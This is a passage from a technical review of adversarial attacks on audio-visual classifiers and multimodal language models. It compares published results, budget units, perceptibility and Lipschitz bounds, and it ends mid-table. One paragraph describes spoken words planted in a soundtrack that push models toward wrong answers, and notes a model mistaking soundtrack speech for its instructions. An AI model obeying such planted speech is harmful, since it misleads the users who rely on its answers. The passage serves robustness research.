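In 2022, Li and colleagues obtained the opposite result on Kinetics-Sounds. They ran the same attack on two classifiers of the same design, one trained on AudioSet and one on Kinetics-Sounds. The sound encoder takes log-mel features and combines convolution with self-attention. The picture encoder applies convolutions over space and time to the sequence of frames, followed by a transformer. The network joins the two streams partway through. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and an L2 budget of 0.1 for whichever stream it altered.

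| Attack | AudioSet mAP | AudioSet AUC | Kinetics-Sounds accuracy | Kinetics-Sounds mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 0.971 | 86.5% | 0.853 |
| Sound only | 0.310 | 0.940 | 85.6% | 0.851 |
| Picture only | 0.339 | 0.954 | 6.6% | 0.541 |
| Both | 0.182 | 0.889 | 5.0% | 0.513 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random clip containing an event higher than a random clip without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

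On AudioSet, the attack on the sound does slightly more damage, lowering mAP by 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the attack on the picture. Li and colleagues describe the two streams as about equally robust and call this interesting, since AudioSet's labels are for sounds. A sound-only network scores 0.383, and adding a clean picture raises that by 0.044. Attacking the picture lowers mAP by twice that amount, so the fused classifier then scores below the sound-only one.

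The joint attack lowers mAP by 0.245, more than the two single-stream attacks combined (0.205). When only one stream is attacked, the clean one evidently makes up for part of the damage.

Li and colleagues found that AudioSet classes with simple sounds, such as sirens, bells and crying children, held up better under attack than those with complex sounds, such as traffic and machinery. The difference of 0.029 between the two average scores could therefore hide classes in which attacks on the picture do more damage.

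On Kinetics-Sounds, the attack on the sound barely lowers accuracy, from 86.5% to 85.6%, or about 14 of the 1,504 validation clips. The attack on the picture reduces the number of correctly labelled clips from about 1,300 to about 100, and altering the sound as well reduces it by only about 24 more.

An attack can also fail because the attacker chose a poor objective. Hussain and colleagues trained perturbations against the question-answering model VideoLLaMA2 with several objectives. The most obvious one, lowering the probability of the correct answer, flipped only 10% of the model's correct answers on AVQA. Pushing the sound encoder's output away from its clean value flipped 89%. Testing only the first objective could have suggested that the sound barely mattered.

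The attack on the sound probably had little effect on Kinetics-Sounds because the fused classifier had learned to make little use of the sound. Poor optimisation is a less likely explanation, since the same attack with the same budget removed more than a quarter of the AudioSet classifier's mAP. Even if the attack had shifted scores too little to flip labels, it should still have changed the ranking of clips, but mAP fell only from 0.853 to 0.851 and AUC stayed at 0.987. Li and colleagues also left out a sound-only baseline for Kinetics-Sounds because its performance was too low to be representative.

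Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to each dataset's main task. AudioSet is about recognising sounds, so its classifier depends heavily on the sound, whereas Kinetics-Sounds is about recognising actions on video. This explanation fits their own two classifiers but not Yang, Wei and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds classifier, which relied on the sound, so the choice of network and training must matter too.

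### The published comparisons side by side

The table below lists the studies that attacked the sound and the picture separately. The figures are accuracies unless marked as mAP. The Tian and Xu results are for MIM, their strongest attack, at the one budget they used on all three datasets. The VGGSound results are for the transformer trained with the first step of CRMT. A dash means the paper's main description of the experiment doesn't mention pretraining.

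| Study | Dataset | Encoders (sound; picture) | Pretraining | Norm | Budget (sound; picture) | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wei and colleagues | Kinetics-Sounds, 31 classes | ResNet18; ResNet18 | – | L2 | 1.0; 1.0 | 64.3% | 11.0% | 61.6% | sound |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues | VGGSound | one transformer for both | none | L2 | 1.0; 1.0 | 47.1% | 23.7% | 42.8% | sound |
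| Li and colleagues, 2022 | AudioSet | convolution and self-attention; video convolution and transformer | – | L2 | 0.1; 0.1 | 0.427 mAP | 0.310 mAP | 0.339 mAP | sound, slightly |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Kinetics-Sounds, 34 classes | same as for AudioSet | – | L2 | 0.1; 0.1 | 86.5% | 85.6% | 6.6% | picture |
| Tian and Xu | Kinetics-Sounds, 27 classes | convolution on waveform; ResNet18 | picture encoder | L-infinity | 0.06; 0.06 | 72.4% | 11.2% | 9.6% | picture, slightly |
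| Tian and Xu | MIT-MUSIC | same | picture encoder | L-infinity | 0.06; 0.06 | 88.5% | 20.2% | 16.3% | picture, slightly |
| Tian and Xu | AVE | same | picture encoder | L-infinity | 0.06; 0.06 | 70.4% | 15.2% | 10.2% | picture, slightly |
| Yang, Lin and colleagues | EPIC-Kitchens | Inception; Inception | – | L-infinity | 0.8; 8/256 | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | neither |

The two attacks in each row can be compared only with each other, and even then equal budgets don't mean equally large changes. Counting rows would also be misleading, because results from the same group share encoders and attack settings. One group found the sound more vulnerable on both its datasets, another found the picture slightly more vulnerable on all three of its datasets, a third found the sound more vulnerable on one dataset and the picture on the other, and a fourth found no difference.

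Large attack budgets can hide a difference between the streams. This may have happened on EPIC-Kitchens, where both attacks reduce accuracy to zero. Accuracy is also close to zero in Tian and Xu's results. Their two attacks differ by 4 clips out of 104 on MIT-MUSIC, which could easily be chance, and by 48 out of 3,103 on Kinetics-Sounds. Curves of accuracy against budget, like those Yang, Wei and colleagues plotted, are more informative because they show which stream fails at a smaller budget.

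The norm might also affect which attack is stronger. The sound attack is stronger in three of the four L2 rows and in none of the four L-infinity rows. But the norm can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' two rows use the same norm, budget and network design, yet the sound attack is stronger in one and the picture attack in the other.

The L2 results are hard to reconcile in absolute terms. On Kinetics-Sounds, Li and colleagues' picture attack lowers performance by 79.9 points with a budget of 0.1, while Yang, Wei and colleagues' lowers it by 2.7 points with ten times that budget. Either the two picture encoders differ enormously in sensitivity, or the groups scaled their pixel values differently. Neither group states its scale, so the budgets can't be used to compare how fragile the pictures are in the two studies.

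### Damage usually follows the stream that the classifier relies on

In the Kinetics-Sounds experiments, which attack does more damage depends on the trained network. Tian and Xu's picture-only classifier was much more accurate than their sound-only one, and their fused classifier was slightly weaker against attacks on the picture than on the sound. Li and colleagues' sound-only baseline was too poor to report, and attacks on the picture did nearly all the damage to their fused classifier. Yang, Wei and colleagues' classifier did better with only the sound than with only the picture, and it was much weaker against attacks on the sound. In all three cases, the more damaging attack was on the stream that gave higher accuracy on its own.

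Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained another Kinetics-Sounds classifier that relied on the picture. Masking part of the picture lowered its accuracy by up to 12.3 points more than masking the same share of the sound. Their gradient attacks altered both streams at once, so they don't show whether attacking the picture alone would also do more damage than attacking the sound alone.

A difference in pretraining could explain the unusual preference for sound in Yang, Wei and colleagues' classifier. Tian and Xu started from a pretrained picture encoder, while Yang, Wei and colleagues mention no pretraining for their main Kinetics-Sounds model. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, they gave a classifier the frames and two records of motion. Under ordinary training, starting from ResNet18 encoders pretrained on the image collection ImageNet raised its clean accuracy from 44.9% to 83.1%. A picture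 encoder trained from scratch on 22,000 Kinetics-Sounds clips might have been similarly weak, leaving the classifier to depend on the sound.

Yang, Wei and colleagues came close to testing this explanation. They also trained an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on Kinetics-Sounds, but they report only attacks on the sound and picture together, which lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 8.7%. Separate attacks would have shown whether a better picture encoder changes which attack does more damage.

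EPIC-Kitchens allows a finer comparison because verbs and nouns have separate scores. In Yang, Lin and colleagues' baselines, leaving out the picture lowers noun accuracy by 10.7 points but verb accuracy by only 3.2. Leaving out the sound lowers noun accuracy by 2.9 points and verb accuracy by 5.1. This makes sense if the picture helps more with recognising objects, such as an onion, and the sound with recognising actions, such as peeling or chopping.

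The standard classifier's accuracy is too close to zero under attack to show a similar pattern, but Yang, Lin and colleagues also trained three versions on attacked clips, and these keep some of their accuracy. In all three, attacking the picture lowers noun accuracy more than attacking the sound does, while the reverse is true for verbs. In the most robust version, noun accuracy is 24.2% after an attack on the picture and 33.3% after an attack on the sound. Verb accuracy is 48.0% and 46.5%, respectively. The verb differences are small, ranging from 1.5 to 4.7 points across the three versions. Even within one classifier, then, which stream is weaker can depend on whether the classifier is predicting the noun or the verb.

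Recent work on unattacked models also shows how reliance on sound or picture changes with the dataset. *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the audio-visual classifier CAV-MAE on VGGSound and on Kinetics50, a set of 50 action classes from Kinetics. It also tested VideoLLaMA and VITA, two language models that accept video and sound. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on each dataset.

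| Model | Dataset | Both streams | Sound alone | Picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | Kinetics50 | 82.3 | 46.0 | 67.0 |
| CAV-MAE | VGGSound | 65.5 | 51.9 | 26.4 |
| VideoLLaMA | Kinetics50 | 78.9 | 17.1 | 76.6 |
| VideoLLaMA | VGGSound | 63.1 | 44.1 | 49.1 |
| VITA | Kinetics50 | 83.6 | 9.9 | 84.3 |
| VITA | VGGSound | 32.0 | 13.0 | 43.0 |

CAV-MAE relies more on the picture for Kinetics50 and more on the sound for VGGSound. The two language models do better with the picture alone than with the sound alone on both datasets, although the difference is small for VideoLLaMA on VGGSound.

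Ordinary noise affects CAV-MAE as these figures would suggest. Zhao and colleagues added six kinds of noise to the sound, including traffic, crowds, rain and wind. Average accuracy fell by 13.0 points on Kinetics50 but by 39.9 points on VGGSound, to slightly below the accuracy with the picture alone. On Kinetics50, they also applied 15 kinds of damage to the picture, such as blur, fog and compression, which lowered accuracy by an average of 22.4 points. Nobody optimised this noise to fool the classifier, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks, but they also show more damage when the classifier relies more on the affected input.

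Zhao and colleagues also ran FGSM and PGD attacks, and found the language models more robust than CAV-MAE. They attacked only the picture, so their results can't show whether the picture or the sound was more vulnerable. Hussain and colleagues attacked only the sound, and they used a different task.

### A stream can mislead more than it helps

Removing a stream shows how much useful information the model gets from it, but an attacker cares about how far the stream can push the model towards a wrong answer. VITA's results on VGGSound show how different these can be. The model scores 43.0% with the picture alone and 32.0% with clean sound added, so the sound clearly affects its answers even though the model does better without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that VITA relies too heavily on the picture and sometimes confuses speech in the soundtrack with its written instructions.

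Even when sound adds little to a model's accuracy on clean clips, an attack on it may do a lot of damage. Adding the sound raises VideoLLaMA's accuracy on Kinetics50 by only 2.3 points over the picture alone, yet Hussain and colleagues' strongest sound attack flipped nearly all of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers on AVQA. The tasks differ, however, and questions about a video may require the sound more often than action labels do.

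An attacker can exploit such influence without gradients. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested models with speech in the soundtrack that named a wrong object or a wrong answer option. The speech moved every model except PandaGPT towards the wrong answer, even on tasks that depend mainly on the picture. The effect was much stronger when the speech named an answer option. The researchers attribute PandaGPT's resistance to its poor ability to process sound, which would also make it ignore helpful speech. Li and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds classifier may resist sound attacks for a similar reason.

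Some of the difference between streams may arise after the encoders. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists both the encoders and the fusion step as possible sources of such asymmetries. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) perturbs the features of one stream at a time instead of the input. The damage varied considerably between streams even at the same attack strength. An encoder's sensitivity to small input changes can't directly explain this, because the perturbation is added after the encoder, although the features of different streams may differ in scale. Concentrating the perturbation on the more vulnerable streams made the attack stronger than treating all streams alike.

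## How can a change to a sound be compared in size with a change to a picture?

Changes to the sound and changes to the picture have no common scale by default, because researchers choose the numerical ranges of the sound values and the pixel values separately. With a budget of 0.06 for both, an attacker might add a loud hiss to the sound and a barely visible speckle to the picture. The claim that attacks on the sound need smaller budgets than attacks on the picture assumes a common scale.

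### The budgets in the published attacks

| Study | Norm | Altered sound input | Sound budget | Altered picture input | Picture budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | L-infinity | 66,150 waveform samples | 0.06 or 0.12 | one frame | 0.06 or 0.12 |
| Yang, Lin and colleagues | L-infinity | spectrogram | 0.8 | frames | 8/256 |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds | L2 | size not stated | 1.0 | three frames | 1.0 |
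| Li and colleagues, 2020 | L2 | 400 by 64 mel features | 0.1 or 0.3 | none | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | L2 | mel features | 0.1 | sequence of frames | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues don't give their budgets in the main text of their paper.

Yang, Lin and colleagues gave the sound a budget of 0.8, which is 25.6 times the picture's, and they don't explain that figure in their description of the attack. How large a change it allows depends on how the spectrogram stores energy. If the values are natural logarithms, adding 0.8 multiplies the energy by 2.2, or 3.5 decibels (dB). If they are base-10 logarithms, it multiplies the energy by 6.3, or 8 dB. If they are already in decibels, the change is only 0.8 dB. Listeners can typically detect a change of about 1 dB in the level of a steady sound, so the same budget could be close to inaudible or quite obvious.

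The same group used 0.8 again for the sound input of their sentiment classifier. That input consists of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise the shape of the spectrum and have a different scale from the spectrogram. On the driving dataset KITTI, they gave camera images and depth maps the same budget of 16/256, although depth-map values represent distances.

### Changing the units can reverse the ranking

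Suppose a programmer multiplies every sound value by ten before it enters the network and divides the weights that act on those values by ten. The classifier's predictions stay the same, but every perturbation of the sound becomes ten times as large under both the L2 and the L-infinity norm, so an attacker needs ten times the budget to have the same effect.

In the toy classifier from the first section, the score for "dog barking" is 3x_a + x_v − 1. A clip with x_a = 0.3 and x_v = 0.4 reaches the decision boundary when the sound changes by 0.1 or the picture by 0.3, so the sound looks like the weaker stream. If the sound is stored as u = 10x_a instead, the score becomes 0.3u + x_v − 1. The sound then has to change by 1.0 to reach the boundary and the picture still by 0.3, so the picture looks like the weaker stream, even though the classifier and the clip are the same as before.

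If the two perturbations in a joint attack share a single L2 budget, the choice of units also affects how that budget is split between them. The most efficient joint perturbation of the toy classifier follows the gradient, whose components are 3 for the sound and 1 for the picture, so 90% of the perturbation's squared length is in the sound. After the change of units, the components are 0.3 and 1, and the sound's share falls to 8%. Li and colleagues' 2022 formula for the joint attack appears to use a shared budget, since it projects both perturbations together.

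The theory in Yang, Wei and colleagues also depends on units. They prove a lower bound on the size of a change to one stream that can flip the label. The bound is the classifier's margin divided by a number that includes the stream's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much that stream's margin can change per unit of input. Multiplying the sound values by ten divides this constant by ten and raises the bound tenfold. The bound is correct in either unit, but comparing the bounds for sound and picture shows which stream is weaker only for the units chosen.

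Some findings hold despite this problem. Li and colleagues preprocessed Kinetics-Sounds in a similar way to AudioSet, so the choice of units can't by itself explain why the stronger attack was on the sound for one dataset and on the picture for the other. Yang, Wei and colleagues used the same units before and after changing the training method, so the units can't by themselves explain why the gap between the two attacks shrank.

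### Converting between L2 and L-infinity

If a perturbation changes each of n input values by the same amount d, its L-infinity norm is d and its L2 norm is d√n. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks such as ResNet, has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1.0 spread evenly over the frame changes each value by 1/388, or about 0.0026, which is about two-thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, a standard choice for attacks on images, allows an L2 norm of up to about 12.

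The table applies the same conversion to the published budgets. The papers don't give the frame size or the range of pixel values, so the conversion assumes frames of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Input | Number of values | L2 norm | Even change per value | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | one frame | 150,528 | 0.1 | 0.00026 | 0.07 |
| L2, 1.0 | one frame | 150,528 | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 0.66 |
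| L2, 1.0 | three frames | 451,584 | 1.0 | 0.0015 | 0.38 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | one frame | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 | 8 |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | one frame | 150,528 | 23.3 | 0.06 | 15.3 |
| L2, 0.1 | 400 by 64 mel features | 25,600 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | – |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 66,150 waveform samples | 66,150 | 15.4 | 0.06 | – |

On these assumptions, the L2 attacks on the picture are tiny. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so saving an attacked frame would round away any change smaller than half a level. A change with an L2 budget of 1.0, spread evenly over three frames, would disappear. Real perturbations are uneven, though, and an attacker could use the same budget to change up to 65,025 values, about 14% of those in the three frames, by one full level each. With a budget of 0.1, only 650 values could change by a full level. The picture attack that reduced the accuracy of Li and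 colleagues' classifier on Kinetics-Sounds to 6.6% might therefore not survive being saved as a video.

Yang, Wei and colleagues' picture attack was much weaker than Li and colleagues', even though its budget was ten times as large (1.0 versus 0.1). Different pixel scales could explain this gap only if Yang, Wei and colleagues' pixel values spanned a range more than ten times wider. For example, if they used raw values from 0 to 255 and Li and colleagues used values from 0 to 1, the budget of 1.0 would be only 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 25 times smaller than Li and colleagues' 0.1.

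Even with the same units, an L2 budget depends on the resolution of the input. If we double the width and height of a frame by copying every pixel into a block of four, the picture and its perturbation look the same, but the perturbation's L2 norm doubles. Sampling a sound four times as often also roughly doubles the L2 norm of noise of a given loudness. Equal L2 budgets therefore allow a larger change per value in whichever stream has fewer values. If Yang, Wei and colleagues' sound input had 25,600 values, like that of Li and colleagues in 2020, a budget of 1.0 spread evenly would change each sound value by 0.006, four times as much as the same budget would change each value in their three frames.

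The L-infinity norm avoids the problem with copied pixels, but an input with more values still gives the attacker more places to change. If the score is linear and all its weights are the same size, the largest shift an attack can cause grows in proportion to the number of values under an L-infinity limit, and to the square root of that number under an L2 limit.

### What a listener would hear

Audio engineers usually describe added noise by its signal-to-noise ratio:

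SNR = 20 · log₁₀(signal level / noise level)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the root-mean-square (RMS) level of the waveform with that of its perturbation. The RMS level is the square root of the average squared amplitude. Multiplying the waveform and its perturbation by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, so the SNR doesn't depend on the units used for the waveform.

FGSM adds or subtracts the full budget at every sample, so its noise has an RMS level equal to the budget. If amplitudes run from −1 to 1 and a clip of a bark has an RMS level of 0.1, a budget of 0.06 gives an SNR of 4.4 dB, and the noise would be plainly audible as a hiss under the bark. At a budget of 0.12, the noise would be louder than the recording. PGD and MIM can change some samples by less than the full budget, so their SNR is at least as high as FGSM's at the same budget.

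| Budget | Loud clip, RMS 0.3 | Medium clip, RMS 0.1 | Quiet clip, RMS 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 34.0 dB | 24.4 dB | 14.0 dB |
| 0.012 | 28.0 dB | 18.4 dB | 8.0 dB |
| 0.06 | 14.0 dB | 4.4 dB | −6.0 dB |
| 0.12 | 8.0 dB | −1.6 dB | −12.0 dB |

Tian and Xu describe their perturbations as imperceptible. They report looking at the attacked frames but don't mention listening to the attacked sounds. Their paper doesn't state the range of the waveform values, so the table doesn't prove the claim wrong. If their software had multiplied the waveforms by 256, for example, a budget of 0.06 on the medium clip would give an SNR of 52.6 dB, and few people would hear the noise. The table includes the two smallest budgets because the strengths in Tian and Xu's plots are a tenth of those in their captions. Even at these smaller strengths, the noise would probably be audible in many clips if amplitudes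 run from −1 to 1.

An average over the whole clip can also hide the most audible part of a perturbation. Suppose a dog barks three times and the background between barks has an RMS level of 0.005. FGSM noise of 0.06 fills those gaps at 22 dB above the background, so a listener would hear it there even if the barks covered it elsewhere. In this covering effect, called auditory masking, a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies harder to hear, both while it lasts and for a fraction of a second before and after. An attacker could use masking by allowing larger changes where the recording is loud and almost none where it is quiet, whereas a single L-infinity budget sets the same limit for both.

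An L2 budget on a spectrogram ignores these differences too. In 2020, Li and colleagues attacked a sound-only classifier whose mAP on clean clips was 0.392. A universal perturbation with an L2 budget of 0.1 lowered this to 0.192 in the lowest 20 of the 64 frequency bands, 0.223 in the next 20, and 0.266 in the highest 24. The same budget therefore does more damage in some bands than in others, and people also hear changes more easily in some bands, but the L2 norm counts all bands equally.

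The perturbation that could use all 64 bands did less damage than the one restricted to the lowest 20, with an mAP of 0.262. An attacker free to use all the bands could have chosen the restricted perturbation, so the search evidently missed a stronger attack.

With an L2 budget of 0.1, no single cell of the spectrogram can change by more than 0.1. If the cells contain natural logarithms of energy, that is at most 0.43 dB, and the average change is far smaller. This perturbation would almost certainly be inaudible, even though it removes a third of the mAP. But if the researchers first rescaled the features to a narrower range, the same budget would allow a larger change in the sound.

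### What a viewer would see

On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.06 allows each colour value in a frame to change by up to 15 grey levels out of 255. That would often be visible as grain in a clear sky or on a plain wall, but harder to see in grass or fur. However, image networks usually receive standardised pixels, which the software produces by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of around 0.225. If an attacker changes those standardised values, the same budget corresponds to only about 3.4 grey levels. This would fit Tian and Xu's observation that the changes to the attacked frames were almost invisible, but they don't say which scale they used.

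An SNR for the picture would not be directly comparable with one for the sound. With an RMS brightness of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, noise of 0.06 gives 18.4 dB, compared with 4.4 dB for the medium clip in the table. The 14 dB difference arises only because the picture's values are larger on average. Brightening the whole frame would raise its SNR further without necessarily making the noise harder to see, so researchers also use measures such as structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the original and altered images. These measures are better guides to what people see, but a picture's similarity score cannot be converted into an equivalent number of decibels for a sound.

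The comparison also depends on how long each change lasts. Tian and Xu's attack on the sound can alter all six seconds, but their picture encoder uses only one frame from a video sampled at eight frames per second. An attacker who knows which frame it will use needs to alter only that one, and a viewer will see it for at most an eighth of a second. A change that is obvious in a still image might go unnoticed in the video. Yang, Wei and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds experiment similarly uses only three frames from a ten-second clip.

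### When no sound matches the attacked spectrogram

An attacker can turn perturbed pixels back into a picture by rounding them and keeping them within the valid range. A perturbed spectrogram is harder to turn back into sound, because its values aren't independent. Neighbouring time windows overlap, so the same waveform samples affect the energies in both.

Changing a spectrogram directly can produce one that no sound has. For example, suppose a sound has three samples, all equal to 1, and its spectrogram uses two overlapping windows, the first containing samples 1 and 2 and the second containing samples 2 and 3. In each window, the low-frequency energy is the square of the sum of the two samples, and the high-frequency energy is the square of their difference, so the energies are 4 and 0. If an attacker changes only the first window's low-frequency energy, from 4 to 9, sample 2 would have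 to be 1.5 or −1.5 to match the first window but 1 or −1 to match the second.

With a real clip, the attacker could look for a waveform whose spectrogram is as close as possible to the perturbed one. The resulting perturbation would be somewhat different and might do less damage. It is better to attack the waveform directly. The steps that compute a spectrogram are differentiable, so the attacker can carry the gradient back through them to the individual samples, and any waveform that results is a real sound.

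An attacker who alters the spectrogram can therefore make changes that may not correspond to any audio file. The only comparable advantage of pixel attacks is that they can make changes smaller than one grey level. This difference could make the sound stream look weaker than it is in the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Yang, Lin and colleagues. It might also affect the results of Yang, Wei and colleagues, whose sound encoder is an image network and so presumably takes a spectrogram. Tian and Xu, who attacked waveforms, found the picture slightly more vulnerable, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this contrast is only weak evidence of an effect. None of these groups attacked the same classifier through both its waveform and its spectrogram.

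### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would start by plotting accuracy against perturbation budget for each stream, from a budget that does no damage to one that reduces accuracy to almost nothing. Tian and Xu plot such curves, as do Yang, Wei and colleagues. But if the horizontal axis shows raw budgets, changing the units stretches one curve relative to the other. Researchers would therefore also need to report the range of the input values, the number of values in each stream, and the SNR of the attacked sound after converting it back to a waveform.

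Researchers could use listening and viewing tests to compare how noticeable the two changes are. In each trial, a participant hears or sees a clean clip and an attacked clip in random order and has to pick the attacked one. Someone who notices no difference will be right about half the time, and will get 60 or more out of 100 trials right only about 3% of the time. Researchers could then plot the classifier's accuracy against the share of correct choices, which means the same thing for sound and picture. Participants should see the picture as part of a playing video, since people would normally see it that way.

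For each clip, the results could be reduced to one ratio per stream:

r = smallest perturbation that flips the label / smallest perturbation that people notice

The ratio r is the size at which an attack flips the label divided by the size at which people notice it. Multiplying the input by ten multiplies both sizes by ten and leaves r unchanged. If r is below one, the attack works before anyone notices it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on the sound flips the label at 0.002 and becomes audible at 0.001, while an attack on the picture flips it at 0.01 and becomes visible at 0.02. The sound attack needs a change five times smaller, but only the picture attack would succeed unnoticed, because its ratio is 0.5 and the sound attack's is 2.

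Yang, Wei and colleagues define the smallest flipping perturbation as the shortest distance from a clip to a point where the correct class ties with another. This distance is hard to calculate exactly for a deep network, and in 2022 Li and colleagues judged such exact checks hardly feasible for a dataset as large as AudioSet. An ordinary attack can give an upper limit, because the smallest flipping perturbation can be no larger than any perturbation that flips the label. Trying ten budgets with twenty PGD steps each would take 200 gradient calculations per clip, or about four million per stream for the 20,126 test clips in that study. A bound like the one from Yang, Wei and colleagues gives a lower limit, and the true value lies between the two. With both ratios for every clip, the researchers could count how often the sound ratio is smaller than the picture ratio, which would test the claim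 about weak sound streams without relying on equal budgets.

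## Why does one stream become the weaker one?

Yang, Wei and colleagues trace a stream's weakness to two causes. The classifier may give the stream a lot of weight, and a small change to the stream's input may cause a large change in the evidence the network extracts from it. They combine both factors in a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that flips the label. The bound applies to classifiers that concatenate the sound and picture features and score them with one linear layer, as Tian and Xu's does.

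### From the score gap to a bound

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a clip "dog barking", and the closest rival class is "siren". An attack that changes the label to "siren" has to close the gap between the two scores. Because the last layer is linear, the gap is a sum:

gap = c_a · m_a + c_v · m_v + b

The audio margin m_a measures how clearly the sound's features favour the dog over the siren. It is the distance from the feature vector f_a to the boundary where the sound favours neither class, with a minus sign if the vector lies on the siren's side. The integration factor c_a converts that distance into points of score. In terms of the last layer's weights:

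c_a = ‖w_dog,a − w_siren,a‖

m_a = (w_dog,a − w_siren,a) · f_a / c_a

The video margin m_v and the factor c_v are defined the same way for the picture, and b is the difference between the two classes' constants.

An attacker changes the sound, not the margin, so the bound also needs the rate at which one affects the other. The Lipschitz constant τ_a is the smallest number that satisfies

|m_a(x_a) − m_a(x_a′)| ≤ τ_a · ‖x_a − x_a′‖

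for every perturbed sound x_a′, with the perturbation measured by its L2 norm. If τ_a is 3, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change the audio margin by at most 0.3.

An audio-only perturbation of size r can therefore reduce the gap by at most c_a · τ_a · r. To bring the gap to zero, it needs a size of

r ≥ gap / (c_a · τ_a)

The product c_a · τ_a is the vulnerability indicator of the sound, η_a. The bound for a video-only attack has the same numerator, but its denominator is η_v = c_v · τ_v.

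A joint attack with perturbations of sizes r_a and r_v can reduce the gap by at most η_a · r_a + η_v · r_v. Its total size r is the square root of r_a² + r_v². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reduction is at most r times the square root of η_a² + η_v², which gives

r ≥ gap / √(η_a² + η_v²)

The toy classifier from the first section, with the score 3x_a + x_v − 1, provides a check. Its indicators are 3 for sound and 1 for picture, and the clip's gap is 0.3, so the single-stream bounds are 0.1 for sound and 0.3 for picture. These equal the budgets that reached the decision boundary, because the toy classifier is linear from input to score.

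Each bound applies to one wrong class, and the one with the second-highest score isn't always the easiest to reach. If that class trails by 1.2 and has a sound indicator of 6, its bound is 0.2. Another class might trail by 1.5 but have an indicator of 10, which gives a bound of only 0.15. A guarantee that the label won't change has to use the smallest bound over all the wrong classes.

### When the sound alone settles the matter

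The invented numbers below are for a clip where the classifier depends mainly on the sound. The two classes have equal constants, so b is zero.

| | Sound | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Integration factor c | 2 | 1 |
| Margin m | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the gap, c · m | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Lipschitz constant τ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Vulnerability indicator η = c · τ | 6 | 0.5 |
| Single-stream bound, 1.2 / η | 0.2 | 2.4 |

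An audio-only perturbation must have size at least 0.2 to make "siren" win, and a video-only perturbation must have size at least 2.4. The joint bound, for perturbing both streams, is 1.2 divided by the square root of 36.25, or about 0.199. This is only 0.3% lower than the audio-only bound, because a unit of change to the picture can move the score only a twelfth as far as a unit of change to the sound. The split that makes the joint bound tight puts 99.3% of the perturbation's squared length into the sound. If both indicators were 6, the joint bound would be 0.141, about 29% lower than the bound for either stream alone.

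The video margin still affects robustness to an audio-only attack, because it is part of the gap. If better training raised the video margin from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap would grow to 1.8 and the bound for the sound to 0.3. Yang, Wei and colleagues therefore expect a preference for one stream to harm robustness both by leaving the neglected stream with a small margin and by giving the preferred one a large integration factor. Ordinary training rewards a stream for separating the classes, regardless of how easily an attacker could change it, so the preferred stream may also have the larger Lipschitz constant.

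On Kinetics-Sounds, they plotted the indicators of their ordinarily trained classifier for pairs of classes and found the sound more vulnerable than the picture. The size of the imbalance depends on the pair, and in principle the weaker stream could too. It could be the sound when the classifier tells dogs from sirens and the picture when it tells dogs from wolves.

### A guarantee is not a measured distance

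The bounds rule out small perturbations, but a perturbation just above the bound may not work. The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest change anywhere in the region it covers, and there may be no direction that steep near a particular clip. In the example, the smallest perturbation that flips the label might be 4 for the sound and 3 for the picture. Both are above their bounds of 0.2 and 2.4, but the picture would be the weaker stream even though its bound is higher.

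The theory alone therefore doesn't prove that attacks on the stream with the larger indicator work better, although Yang, Wei and colleagues draw that conclusion from it. The conclusion also needs their attack experiments, whose results on Kinetics-Sounds match the indicators. They acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant takes a lot of computation. An estimate based on a sample of perturbations can miss the steepest direction, and the resulting bound would then be too large to be a guarantee.

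As explained in the previous section, changing the units of the input changes the indicator. Rescaling the sound features and their weights in the same way changes c_a but not the scores or the indicator, so a large c_a is not evidence of a preference for sound unless the two sets of features have comparable scales. The contribution to the gap, c_a · m_a, is a better measure.

A classifier can also have a weak stream that it hardly relies on. Suppose that, in the table, the audio margin were 0.1 and the video margin 1.0, with everything else unchanged. The sound would contribute 0.2 to the gap and the picture 1.0, so the gap would still be 1.2 and all three bounds would stay the same. Attack results alone could not distinguish the two classifiers, but removing the sound would, because the dog's lead would shrink to 0.2 in the first and to 1.0 in the second. This may be why Yang, Wei and colleagues'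 training method made the classifier depend about equally on both streams but still left the sound much easier to attack.

### How a classifier comes to prefer one stream

In many datasets, one stream is more informative than the other. The table shows the performance of networks trained on sound alone, on pictures alone and on both, as reported in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) and *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022). CREMA-D contains 7,442 clips of actors speaking short lines, labelled with six emotions.

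| Study | Dataset | Measure | Sound alone | Picture alone | Both, trained jointly |
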